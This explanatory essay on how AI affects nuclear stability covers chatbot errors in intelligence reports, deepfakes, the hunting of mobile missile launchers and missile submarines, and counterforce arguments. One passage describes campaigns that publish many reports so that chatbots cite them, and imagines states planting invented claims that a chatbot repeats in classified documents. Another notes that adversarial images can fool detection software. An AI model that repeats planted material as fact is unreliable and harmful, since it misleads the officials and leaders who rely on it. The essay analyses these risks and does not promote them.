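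Analysts had more time than they would in missile warning. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles in six hours, so American forces could have followed it while analysts checked the report again. In 1993, American intelligence, working without AI, wrongly claimed that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US Navy ships shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. Waiting for the inspection kept the mistake from causing anything worse than a diplomatic embarrassment.

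AI may be making such patience harder to keep up. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that it increases the pressure on analysts to report quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to it may trust it too readily. After another intelligence failure in the same war, Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said there is no excuse for a command that does not verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

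### What a familiar format conceals

*Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site CHIP, calls the incident a kind of "laundering of authority". Someone who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows where it came from, but the next person receives it as a document with the usual headings, through the usual channel, and reasonably assumes that an analyst has weighed the evidence.

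That assumption used to be fairly safe because reports in this format took work to write. An analyst who had to describe the source and justify the conclusion would often notice a gap. Software can now fill in the same headings in seconds without anyone doing that work. It may also drop a qualification, so that "could be consistent with" in the chatbot's answer becomes "is carrying" in the report. It is not publicly known whether this happened here.

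Commanders would not quickly learn from experience to distrust the format. Suppose that 95 per cent of serious claims in conventional reports are right, but only 30 per cent of those that an analyst has taken unchecked from a chatbot. If one report in ten is now unchecked, 88.5 per cent of all reports are still right, and a commander may not notice the decline, even though the unchecked reports produce 61 per cent of the errors. A commander who could tell the two kinds apart could act on the conventional reports and send the unchecked ones back.

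Nuclear warning has had the same problem without language models. The faulty chip of June 1980 sent false numbers in the usual message format, and officers recognized that they were false by checking the direct sensor feeds. In the ship case, officials also found the error by checking what the report was based on, but the military had already begun to act on it.

### Would it happen in attack warning?

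A chatbot is unlikely to cause a false missile alarm in the same way. Satellites and radars measure heat and movement directly, whereas the analyst had to infer the ship's cargo from documents because it was hidden inside the hull. The American two-sensor rule also guards against a single mistaken source, and warning crews rehearse their decisions.

Dedicated sensors and trained crews can still fail together, especially when the crew is rushed. On 22 December 2024, during a Houthi attack, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American fighter that its crew mistook for an anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The crew had far better instruments than the analyst but much less time. A data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times'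 *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes a finding of "expectation and false belief" that the link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working.

The ship incident is more relevant to strategic warning, where analysts also infer intentions from scattered documents and intercepts. A language model could misread a maintenance order as an order to move warheads out of storage, and that mistake could reach a leader in a standard report days before any sensor raised an alarm.

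The mistake would then affect how the leader interpreted an alarm. In the hypothetical severe crisis described earlier, an alarm raised the estimated chance of attack from 1 to 50 per cent. If the leader already put the chance at 10 per cent because of a false intelligence report, the same alarm would raise it to about 92 per cent. A leader whose threshold for striking was 90 per cent would wait in the first case but have grounds to strike in the second, though the sensors had performed identically. If a second sensor then detected nothing, the estimate would return only to 10 per cent, because the sensors cannot correct the mistake in the report.

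No published evidence suggests that anyone considered a nuclear strike or that the false report reached the president. The more plausible danger was that Chinese leaders, who would have known the cargo was harmless, might have taken the boarding for a deliberate provocation with a made-up pretext. In the middle of a war, they would have found it hard to believe a truthful American explanation that a chatbot had made a mistake.

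### Fabricated video and planted reports

The chatbot's error was presumably an accident, but people can also create false evidence on purpose. Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security researcher, discusses this danger in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025). AI has made it much easier to produce deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, images or recordings. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another convinced some people that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare full mobilisation.

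Dumbacher argues that in an extreme case a deepfake could persuade the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an enemy had begun a first strike. She also worries that intelligence software could raise a false alarm about a mobilisation or a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. She wants people to keep control of early warning in every nuclear-armed state until engineers can prevent hallucinations and spoofing.

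A fake video of a missile attack would be a poor way to deceive the United States or Russia, whose satellites and radars would show no missiles. It would be more dangerous to a country with few sensors of its own. Fake evidence of preparations, such as a video of launchers leaving their base or a president calling up reservists, is harder for any country to dismiss, because sensors built to detect missiles in flight can't disprove it. Deepfakes could also undermine reassurance, because a country now has a reason to doubt a genuine video in which an opponent's leader says that an exercise is only an exercise.

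Human control helps less against this kind of deception than against a faulty sensor, because deepfakes are made to fool people. People handled the ship report at every stage. People who assess such reports need a way to trace a video to its origin and a channel to the other government that an outsider cannot imitate.

Written material is easier to plant, and its claims can reach a leader who never sees the original. *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, August 2026) describes how the Israel-backed Hanover Institute published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology designed to get chatbots to cite them. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the text and that ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity have cited the material.

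That campaign targeted public opinion, but a state that wanted two rivals to clash could use the same method to publish dozens of invented reports about a ship or a missile base. A chatbot that combined public sources with secret files, as the analyst's did, could then repeat the false claim in a classified document. The number of reports would make the claim look well supported, much as ten KGB offices reporting one alert could look like ten pieces of evidence. Nothing published suggests that planted material caused the error about the Chinese ship.

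A leader who consults a chatbot directly would also bypass the officials who caught that error. In late October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, wrote to President Donald Trump about reports that he had spent hours talking to Elon Musk's chatbot Grok in December 2025. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, they cited the ship incident and asked for a private briefing by 11 November on the president's use of chatbots, including any past incidents that raised concerns.

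## Hunting mobile missile launchers

Mobile launchers survive an attack by moving before a missile can hit them. Russia, China and North Korea all rely partly on such launchers. To disarm one of these countries, an attacker would have to find every launcher, tell it apart from ordinary lorries and track it until a weapon hit. AI can speed up each of these tasks, but it can also help crews hide their launchers.

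### Why missiles went onto lorries

The American political scientists Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, describe three ways to protect a nuclear force: put it in hardened silos or shelters, hide it, or own so many weapons that some will survive. They argue that accurate missiles have made hardening largely ineffective. By their estimate, an American submarine-launched missile had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 per cent chance in 2017. Silos are also easy to find from space, and an attacker can aim two or three warheads at each.

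Mobile launchers rely on hiding and have little protection once an enemy sees them. Lieber and Press call concealment a "fail deadly" strategy. If an enemy finds a new way to locate the launchers, the whole force can become vulnerable almost overnight, and its owner may not know.

Mobile launchers are easiest to attack before they leave their bases. Most countries keep them in shelters in peacetime and would send them out only in a crisis. Lieber and Press modelled strikes on five hypothetical hardened sites in North Korea. In their model, ten large warheads exploding near the ground would kill millions of people across the Korean peninsula. Twenty very small, accurate nuclear bombs, exploding high enough to avoid most of the fallout, would also destroy the sites but kill vastly fewer people. The lower death toll weakens one reason a leader might have for holding back, but only if the launchers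 are still at their bases.

### Sorting, linking and predicting

Satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get during only about 30 per cent of hours over land (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024, *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*). Radar works at night and through cloud, but was long too expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 radar satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, and could take detailed images of a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small radar satellites for $5 million to $10 million each. Each scans roughly a hundredth as much ground as one of the satellites in the 2007 estimate, so continuous coverage would take hundreds or thousands of them. A thousand would cost at most $10 billion to build.

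Human analysts could not keep up with the images from such a fleet, so software would have to sort them first. This is difficult because launchers are rare. Suppose a country has 50 launchers and 100,000 lorries, and the software flags 95 per cent of the launchers but also 1 per cent of the lorries. It will flag about 48 launchers and 1,000 lorries, so only one flagged vehicle in 22 is a launcher. If the software looks at every vehicle again and its errors are unrelated to those of the first look, it will flag only about ten lorries both times. But it may flag the same lorry twice if the load looks like a missile.

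The software then has to link sightings of the same vehicle. If 24 minutes pass between two images, a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel up to 16 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres. If there is one lorry for every ten square kilometres, about 80 lorries could be the one in the earlier image. Size, speed and direction rule out many. Radio signals can narrow the search further, because several satellites that pick up the same transmission can locate its source.

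Software can also predict where a launcher will go next. A heavy launcher needs strong bridges and wide bends, and its crew has to reach a shelter or a firing site. Years of images may show which routes the crews practise on. If the forecast is good, a drone can wait at the right junction, but a crew that suspects this can take a road it has not practised on.

In 2018 Reuters revealed a secret Pentagon programme to use machine learning to anticipate missile launches by North Korea and others, and to track and target the missiles. How well such software works is mostly secret, but one public result is poor. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program trained to recognise a single missile seen at a slant. When tested on data showing several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 per cent. Image recognition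 has improved a great deal since that result became public in 2021. But the program failed because the test did not resemble its training examples, and missile crews trying to avoid detection will try to create the same mismatch.

### North Korea's roads

Lieber and Press tested their argument on a hypothetical American-led hunt for a small force of North Korean nuclear missiles. They assumed that the launchers would leave hardened shelters during a conflict, and that a radar satellite could detect moving lorry-sized vehicles in a strip 150 kilometres wide. They then mapped the country's roads and calculated which stretches the mountains would hide from the radar.

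A satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres of the Korean peninsula could see 90 per cent of North Korea's roads on average. If the United States and its closest allies shared data from about twenty military and intelligence satellites, North Korean launcher crews would have as little as 24 minutes between passes. Four large drones circling 80 kilometres outside the country could continuously watch 54 per cent of the roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country could inspect traffic on 84 per cent, if each were allowed five minutes to reach a suspicious vehicle. The two groups together would cover 97 per cent.

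These are percentages of roads, not of launchers. A drone with a clear view of a road may still mistake a launcher for a lorry, and it can't see into a tunnel. The stealthy drones also need cues from another sensor about where to look, and they have to survive over hostile territory. Lieber and Press acknowledge these limits. Their numbers support their claim that a state can no longer take the safety of hidden forces for granted, but do not show that a disarming strike would work.

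North Korea's force is also larger now. 38 North's *Is North Korea Pursuing a “Juche-Oriented” Nuclear Triad?* (2026) counts more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. Perhaps only a few would carry nuclear warheads, but an attacker would have to destroy all the launchers unless it knew which ones did.

### From a sighting to a strike

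A sighting of a mobile launcher soon goes out of date. In 30 minutes, about the flight time of an intercontinental missile, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move up to 20 kilometres. If it could drive in any direction, it would be somewhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres, compared with about 35 square kilometres after five minutes.

If a nuclear warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres, three warheads would cover the area a launcher could reach in five minutes, but the area it could reach in 30 minutes would need at least 45. A launcher that has to stay on one road could be anywhere along a 40-kilometre stretch after half an hour, which seven warheads would cover. Fetter and Sankaran give similar figures of up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road and at least several dozen for one that can use several roads or drive across country.

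An attacker could save most of those warheads by sending a missile the launcher's new position during the flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates because it fears an enemy might interfere with them. A ballistic missile also releases its warheads about ten minutes after launch, and they cannot steer after that. An aircraft or drone already overhead can strike within minutes, so the hunt depends heavily on who controls the air.

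An attacker also has to find and destroy many launchers. If the chance of success against each one is p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all n launchers is p to the power n. The expected number of survivors is n × (1 − p).

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 50 launchers: chance of getting all | 50 launchers: expected survivors | 200 launchers: chance of getting all | 200 launchers: expected survivors |
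|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 5 | practically zero | 20 |
| 95% | 8% | 2.5 | 0.004% | 10 |
| 99% | about 60% | 0.5 | 13% | 2 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 0.05 | 82% | 0.2 |

Even a 95 per cent chance of destroying a launcher is hard to reach, because several steps must all succeed. If the attacker has to detect, identify, track and hit the launcher, each step must work almost 99 per cent of the time. AI might greatly improve the first three steps without improving the fourth.

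In a real attack, the launchers' chances of escape probably wouldn't be independent. A decoy that fools the software once may fool it everywhere, so one launcher's escape would make others more likely. In the extreme case, the tracking system has a 95 per cent chance of working perfectly and otherwise fails completely. An average of 2.5 launchers out of 50 would still survive, but the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all and a 5 per cent chance of destroying none. Shared errors therefore make complete success more likely, but also make it more likely that the whole force survives to retaliate. A leader who hears only that the system is "95 per cent effective" can't tell whether its errors are independent or shared.

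### Models of China's forces

In models of a strike on China, its launchers are more likely to survive, at least once they have left their bases. Wu (2020), in *Living with Uncertainty*, calculated how well Chinese forces would have survived a Soviet attack in 1984 and an American one in 2000 or 2010, and found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". Wu concluded that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence, which requires only that the attacker cannot be sure of destroying the force. In a 2019 talk at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Wu said the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, because China has the money and skill to respond.

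CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, written after the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and 2035. It estimates that no silo missiles would be likely to survive an American nuclear strike in 2025, and only two or three in 2035. Few mobile launchers would survive a surprise attack in peacetime. If the launchers had gone on high alert and moved to underground sites before the attack, at most 22 would survive in the 2030s, with fewer than 30 working warheads between them. This last estimate assumes that American surveillance keeps improving.

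Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each could devastate American cities. Advocates of missile defence hope that future interceptors could stop an attack of about that size, so a president might be more tempted to combine a strike with missile defence than to rely on either alone. But CSIS considers trying this combination dangerous. The United States would have to keep about half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, and an attack on China would use up too many of the rest.

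The model depends on estimates of how likely American sensors are to detect each launcher, and nobody outside the two governments can check those estimates. It still shows how much a strike's chance of success depends on hitting the launchers before they disperse.

### The campaigns against Iran's launchers

Israel, later joined by the United States, has twice tried to destroy Iran's large force of mobile launchers, whose missiles carried conventional warheads. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of Iran's force. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu claimed more than half, according to Atashjameh's article for the US Marine Corps University. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the next ones. CSIS attributes the results to years of spying, attack drones that Israel had smuggled into Iran, and precision strikes, and does not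 mention AI.

The 2026 war was longer, and the estimates again disagree. On 11 March, less than two weeks into the fighting, Israel's military chief said the campaign had destroyed about two-thirds of Iran's launchers (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, 2026). Later that month a senior Israeli officer raised the claim to more than 335 launchers, or 70 per cent of Iran's launch capacity. In early April, CNN reported that American intelligence believed about half of the launchers were intact. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, also concluded in May that Iran had lost about half.

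Much of the gap between the American and Israeli counts may come from launchers stuck underground. CNN noted that the American count of intact launchers might include them. Israel counted them as out of action. One set of Israeli figures from March put about 200 launchers as destroyed and another 80 as trapped behind bombed tunnel entrances. A trapped launcher can't fire that day, but its crew may dig it out. By May, according to a New York Times report cited in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026), Iran had regained the use of 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz.

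Estimates of the missiles destroyed are even less certain than estimates of the launchers. Stewart, Ali and colleagues reported in *US can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (2026) that near the end of March the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles. Attackers who had controlled the sky for a month could not tell what they had destroyed, so a leader planning a disarming strike should not expect to know within minutes.

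There is no public count of the launchers that kept firing. Iran had fired about 500 ballistic missiles by the fourth day of the war, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. A Pentagon official told Stewart and colleagues that Iran's missile and drone attacks were down about 90 per cent by late March. Iran still fired 15 ballistic missiles at the United Arab Emirates on 26 March.

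If half the launchers survived and missile fire fell by 90 per cent, each surviving launcher was firing only a fifth as often as before. Some crews were probably hiding, and others may have been short of missiles they could reach. Keeping crews in hiding is a success in a conventional war, but it is worth much less against nuclear missiles, because each launcher needs to fire only once. If a force of 50 nuclear launchers suffered the same losses, it would have about 25 left after five weeks by the American estimate of about half destroyed, and 15 by Israel's figure of 70 per cent.

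American forces used AI to help choose targets in 2026, but none of these estimates shows how many launchers software found, or how many of them would have been found by pilots, drone crews and informants without it. The two campaigns are therefore good evidence of what spies, drones, aircraft and software can together do to launchers, but weak evidence of how much AI contributed.

Control of the air made much of this possible, because Israeli and American aircraft and drones could stay over Iran, wait for a launcher to appear and attack it within minutes. CSIS points out that the United States could not count on doing that over China. Russia also has far stronger air defences than Iran had. China is about six times the size of Iran, and Russia about ten times. Without aircraft overhead, the attacker has to rely on satellites to find the launchers and on missiles that need 20 minutes or more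 to arrive, by which time a launcher could again be anywhere within the 1,260 square kilometres.

Some attacks don't require control of the air. In June 2025 Ukraine hit about 40 Russian military aircraft, including nuclear-capable bombers, with small drones that it had hidden in cargo trucks inside Russia. But those aircraft were parked in the open at known bases.

Iran's crews also revealed their positions by firing, whereas a disarming strike has to find launchers before they fire. But the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued in 2014 that hunts in conventional wars, such as the failed American search for Iraqi mobile missiles in 1991, can understate the danger to nuclear forces, because states devote far better intelligence to more important targets. An attacker willing to use nuclear weapons would also not need to know each launcher's exact position.

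### Hiding from software

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI can help the side hiding launchers as well as the side hunting them, because it can be used for deception. Older deceptions can also work well. In the 1980s Soviet engineers worked on a mobile intercontinental missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran write that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads. Disguising launchers as lorries can work better than building decoy launchers, because the lorries already on the roads serve as decoys.

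Generative AI could cheaply produce radio messages that resemble those of a real missile unit, and an army could set up hundreds of false transmitters for each real one. The hunted state could also exploit weaknesses in the hunter's software. Researchers have shown that changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier misidentify an object. An image that fools one classifier often fools classifiers built by other teams. The state could therefore train its own launcher detector, test camouflage against it and expect some of the camouflage that works to fool a rival's detector it has never seen.

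Hunters can train their software on such tricks, but that mainly protects it against tricks they know about. A state can keep its best decoys hidden until a war, so that no rival can train software on them. In 2020 a group of researchers defeated 13 proposed defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning software. Neither side has found a method that always wins, and in a nuclear attack the hunter has no time to adjust. During the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers had to change the Patriot defence system's software eleven times before it could cope with Iraqi missiles that accidentally broke up in flight.

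Lieber and Press still expect the hunters to keep their advantage, because hunters are usually richer and a launcher crew has to hide from every type of sensor at once. Many precautions also create new weaknesses. Crews who keep off the coastal roads to avoid offshore drones crowd into a smaller area inland. Crews who stop using their radios are harder to find but may not receive an order to fire. Tunnels hide launchers from satellites, but Iran's experience shows that an attacker can bomb the entrances. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, describes the hunt and the missiles as two systems that evolve together, so any verdict on which side is ahead is temporary.

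The hunter must destroy nearly every launcher because the hider needs only a few left to retaliate, and more spending does not easily overcome that advantage. Geist's argument looks stronger for a large country with good air defences, but Lieber and Press may well be right about a small country with a few dozen launchers and weak air defences.

Decoys and camouflage can deter an attacker without reassuring the defender. A leader who suspects that some targets are decoys has a good reason not to strike. But the defender can't know whether its deception works, since a rival that has seen through it will keep quiet.

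### Larger forces and faster launch

A hunted state can also build more launchers. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, going from 50 to 200 raises the expected number of survivors from 2.5 to ten. This makes waiting safer, but it also gives rivals a reason to build more weapons. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their argument, warns that cutting nuclear arsenals could therefore be destabilising while the tools for hunting them improve.

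Launch on warning would protect even launchers the enemy had found, as long as the sensors were right. In *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned that American capabilities might push China to build a larger force or adopt launch on warning.

China now appears to be doing both. For several years, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described a move towards an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would fire after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. ORF, an Indian think tank, calls a change to launch on warning "probable". China is also adding about 350 silos, which is consistent with such a change because silo missiles that are unlikely to survive an attack are far more useful if they can be launched before it lands.

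It is less clear how close China is to being able to launch on warning. It had only three early-warning satellites in orbit in 2025, according to CSIS, which did not consider its system robust enough for this. China would also have to stop storing warheads apart from the missiles it meant to launch on warning. Its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first does not necessarily rule out such a launch, because a government could regard it as retaliation.

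A leader who fears being killed or cut off may also authorize officers in advance to fire. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose. Horowitz writes that, by most accounts, Perimeter would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets that broadcast the order if it detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attacks the country's nuclear command. These arrangements make killing the leader less useful to an attacker, but they also mean that more people, or a machine, can start a nuclear war by mistake.

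Horowitz argues that states sure of their second strike have less reason to take risks with AI. He sees this as one reason American officials have been cautious about AI at the core of their nuclear system. Russia, which considers itself weaker in conventional war, has shown interest in uncrewed bombers and an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. If he is right, a state that gets better at tracking a rival's launchers can make nuclear command more dangerous without automating any of its own, because the rival becomes less sure of its second strike and has more reason to take risks with AI.

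China's history does not neatly fit the argument that an insecure second strike pushes a state into taking more risks with its nuclear forces. By Wu's calculations, China's second strike was in doubt for decades, yet it kept its force small, stored warheads apart from missiles and did not plan to fire on warning. Horowitz says only evidence from the coming years can test his argument. China will probably supply some of it, because it is building up its forces and its warning system while the tools for hunting its launchers improve.

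## Finding missile submarines, and whether AI could end secure retaliation

A state that could find every mobile launcher would still have to deal with its opponent's missile submarines. Missing even one could ruin a disarming strike, because one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast. They think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s a state far ahead in AI might be able to destroy an enemy's missile submarines along with the rest of its nuclear forces.

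### Listening for submarines

Seawater blocks radar and almost all radio signals, so navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to pick up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It does not reveal the listener, but it shows only the direction of the noise, so the hunter has to manoeuvre to work out the distance.

Slow submarines are very hard to hear. Stefanick cites a Chinese study of how far away American sonar could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. The study's detection ranges come from the sonar's specifications and a model of how sound travels in the strait, not from a sea trial.

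| Passive sonar | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol can move slowly, so the shorter ranges matter most. Background noise also changes with place and season. In the deep South China Sea, it can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Stefanick cites the 2009 collision of a British and a French missile submarine in the Atlantic as an example of how hard submarines are to detect, even from other submarines.

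Active sonar sends a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it can find a silent submarine. But the submarine can detect the pulse from much further away than the hunter can detect the echo, so the submarine has a chance to escape. In the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar has a typical range of only 3.5 to 5 kilometres.

Machine learning can help pick out a submarine's faint signal from the noise of ships, waves and animals. As in missile warning, though, a more sensitive setting produces more false alarms. If a network makes a million checks an hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one of every 100,000, its operators will get 240 false contacts a day. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail even with unlimited computing power.

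The US Navy tried AI sonar at sea in July 2026, during an exercise near Hawaii. According to *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* (Peck, 2026), helicopters dropped floating sonar sensors, and Lockheed Martin software helped the crews identify the sounds the sensors picked up. When a new sound turned up, operators on the ground labelled it, retrained the software and sent the helicopter an update. Lockheed says retraining takes less than five minutes and that a crew can now monitor eight sensors at once, twice as many as before. These figures describe the crew's workload, and Peck reports no detection range, miss rate or false-alarm rate. The software can learn a new submarine's sound only after somebody has recorded it.

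Other recent claims are also hard to apply to missile submarines. The Dutch armed forces say that a fibre-optic array towed behind a ship can detect targets more than 100 kilometres away, and the British navy has begun testing it, according to Digi24's *O tehnologie „potențial revoluționară”*. The system listens for surface warships as well as submarines, and the range claim does not include the target's type or speed. The array's size may matter more than its range, since it fits in a three-metre container and could go on civilian ships, which would allow many more arrays at sea. At the US Navy's Lanternfish exercise in 2026, a company used passive arrays to detect underwater drones and active sensors to locate them, according to TechRadar's *This company wants to stop underwater drones and even submarines*. Chinese media said in 2025 that researchers had built AI that combines sonar data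 with water temperature and salinity, but Peck mentions no sea trial of it.

### Magnetism, wakes and lasers

A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft can detect the distortion from about a kilometre away, but the signal weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor that works at six kilometres has to be 216 times as sensitive. Some developers claim that range for new quantum sensors. Software could help these sensors by subtracting natural variations in the field. Even with a range of six kilometres, an aircraft needs to know roughly where to look.

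A moving submarine also stirs the water, and the disturbance can reach the surface, where radar satellites may detect it through cloud and at night. In simulations by Chinese researchers, a satellite could detect a wake in the right conditions, but the chance fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Machine learning might detect fainter wakes, but it cannot detect a wake that waves have erased.

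Satellites could instead fire laser pulses into the sea and look for reflections. Pimpale says this could reveal even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface. The method needs clear skies, but clouds cover between half and nearly 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed over. Any other object ten metres across would produce a false contact.

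AI might help most by combining these methods, since a faint sound, a possible wake and a small magnetic disturbance could together indicate a submarine even if each is too weak to be convincing alone. But the sensors would have to observe the same patch of water at about the same time, and a magnetic sensor covers a much smaller area than sonar does.

### Searching, following and reporting back

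The easiest way to find a submarine is to wait where it has to pass. In the Cold War, Soviet submarines had to cross the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. American seabed microphones picked them up there, and quieter American attack submarines followed them. Stefanick quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were."

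Russia and China now keep their missile submarines mostly in "bastions", areas near their coasts that ships, aircraft and seabed sensors can protect. American submarines can disappear into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. If T is the time it would take to sweep an area once, the chance of finding a submarine that moves about at random within it after searching for time t is roughly

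1 − e^(−t/T).

Suppose a searcher travels at 20 kilometres an hour and can detect a submarine five kilometres away on either side. It covers 200 square kilometres an hour, so one sweep of ten million square kilometres takes 50,000 hours. One full sweep has a 63 per cent chance of finding the submarine, because the submarine can move into water that the searcher has already covered. Reaching 95 per cent takes three sweeps, and a navy would need about 6,250 searchers to complete them within a day. If AI doubled the detection range, the navy would still need about 3,100.

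The navy must then keep following every submarine until the attack. Underwater drones could do this more cheaply than crewed submarines, and AI could improve their navigation and decision-making. Power and communication are harder problems. Russia's Surrogat-V drone, a sophisticated decoy, has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, which it would cover in less than six days at ten kilometres an hour. A drone may reveal itself if it reports by sound, and may lose its target if it surfaces to use a satellite.

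A country defending its missile submarines can also use the new sensors. A crew that suspects its submarine is being followed can lead the follower past friendly sensors, and decoys can play recordings of a real submarine. Stefanick points out that it is easier to build and maintain such defences near home than to operate a search system off a distant coast. If both sides search at random and the defender's sensors find intruders at three times the rate at which an intruder finds missile submarines, the defender makes the first detection 75 per cent of the time.

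Stefanick's case is strongest for American submarines in the open ocean. Chinese missile submarines have less room, and some of their bastions are shallow, which makes wakes easier to see. In a conventional war, American forces hunting Chinese attack submarines might also sink a missile submarine by mistake. Chinese leaders could interpret the sinking as the start of a disarming strike.

### Six things at once

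Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, lists six things an attacker would have to achieve together. He thinks they have been too expensive, not physically impossible.

1. Prevent launch on warning. Submarine missiles on a low, flat path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, and cyberattacks could delay or confuse the defender's warning system.
2. Find and destroy every missile submarine within minutes. Large groups of radar and laser satellites would search the oceans, and underwater drones would follow what they found.
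3. Find and destroy the mobile launchers, using the same radar satellites.
4. Destroy the silos. Their positions are known, but they can fire quickly and need almost a direct hit, so the attacker needs missiles that are both fast and very accurate.
5. Intercept whatever the defender still manages to fire, with tens of thousands of interceptors waiting in orbit.
6. Overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Like Lieber and Press, Pimpale expects small, accurate warheads to kill far fewer people, perhaps tens of thousands instead of millions.

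His argument depends on how much each side must spend to counter the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the arms race. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, the defender gains the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to reduce military costs by about a factor of ten by automating design, testing paperwork and management.

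The accounts he uses do not fully support that. At two American rocket companies, research and development took 28 to 48 per cent of spending and administration 21 or 22 per cent. If AI eliminated both, total costs would fall by only a half to two-thirds. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale replies that some production costs are also office work and that the price of many components mostly reflects design and testing. But mass production already spreads design and testing costs over many units, so an attacker saves less per interceptor by automating design as the fleet grows. A $10 billion design bill adds $10 million to the price of each of 1,000 interceptors, but only $100,000 to each of 100,000.

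In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of the argument, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible. Most submarines would then be in port and the launchers in their garages, so the attacker would have to find only a few submarines at sea. More submarines would go to sea in a crisis, which adds to the pressure to strike before an opponent disperses its forces.

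### Three routes to ending retaliation

Winter-Levy and Lalwani identify three ways an attacker could escape nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike", disable the command system that orders retaliation, or build missile defences good enough to stop the missiles fired in response.

They doubt the first route because the attacker would have to find submarines, launchers and silos at the same moment, with no chance to test the whole operation. They ask what a president would do if told that an AI system knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Even a president who believed this would have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons to act on it. They also note that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

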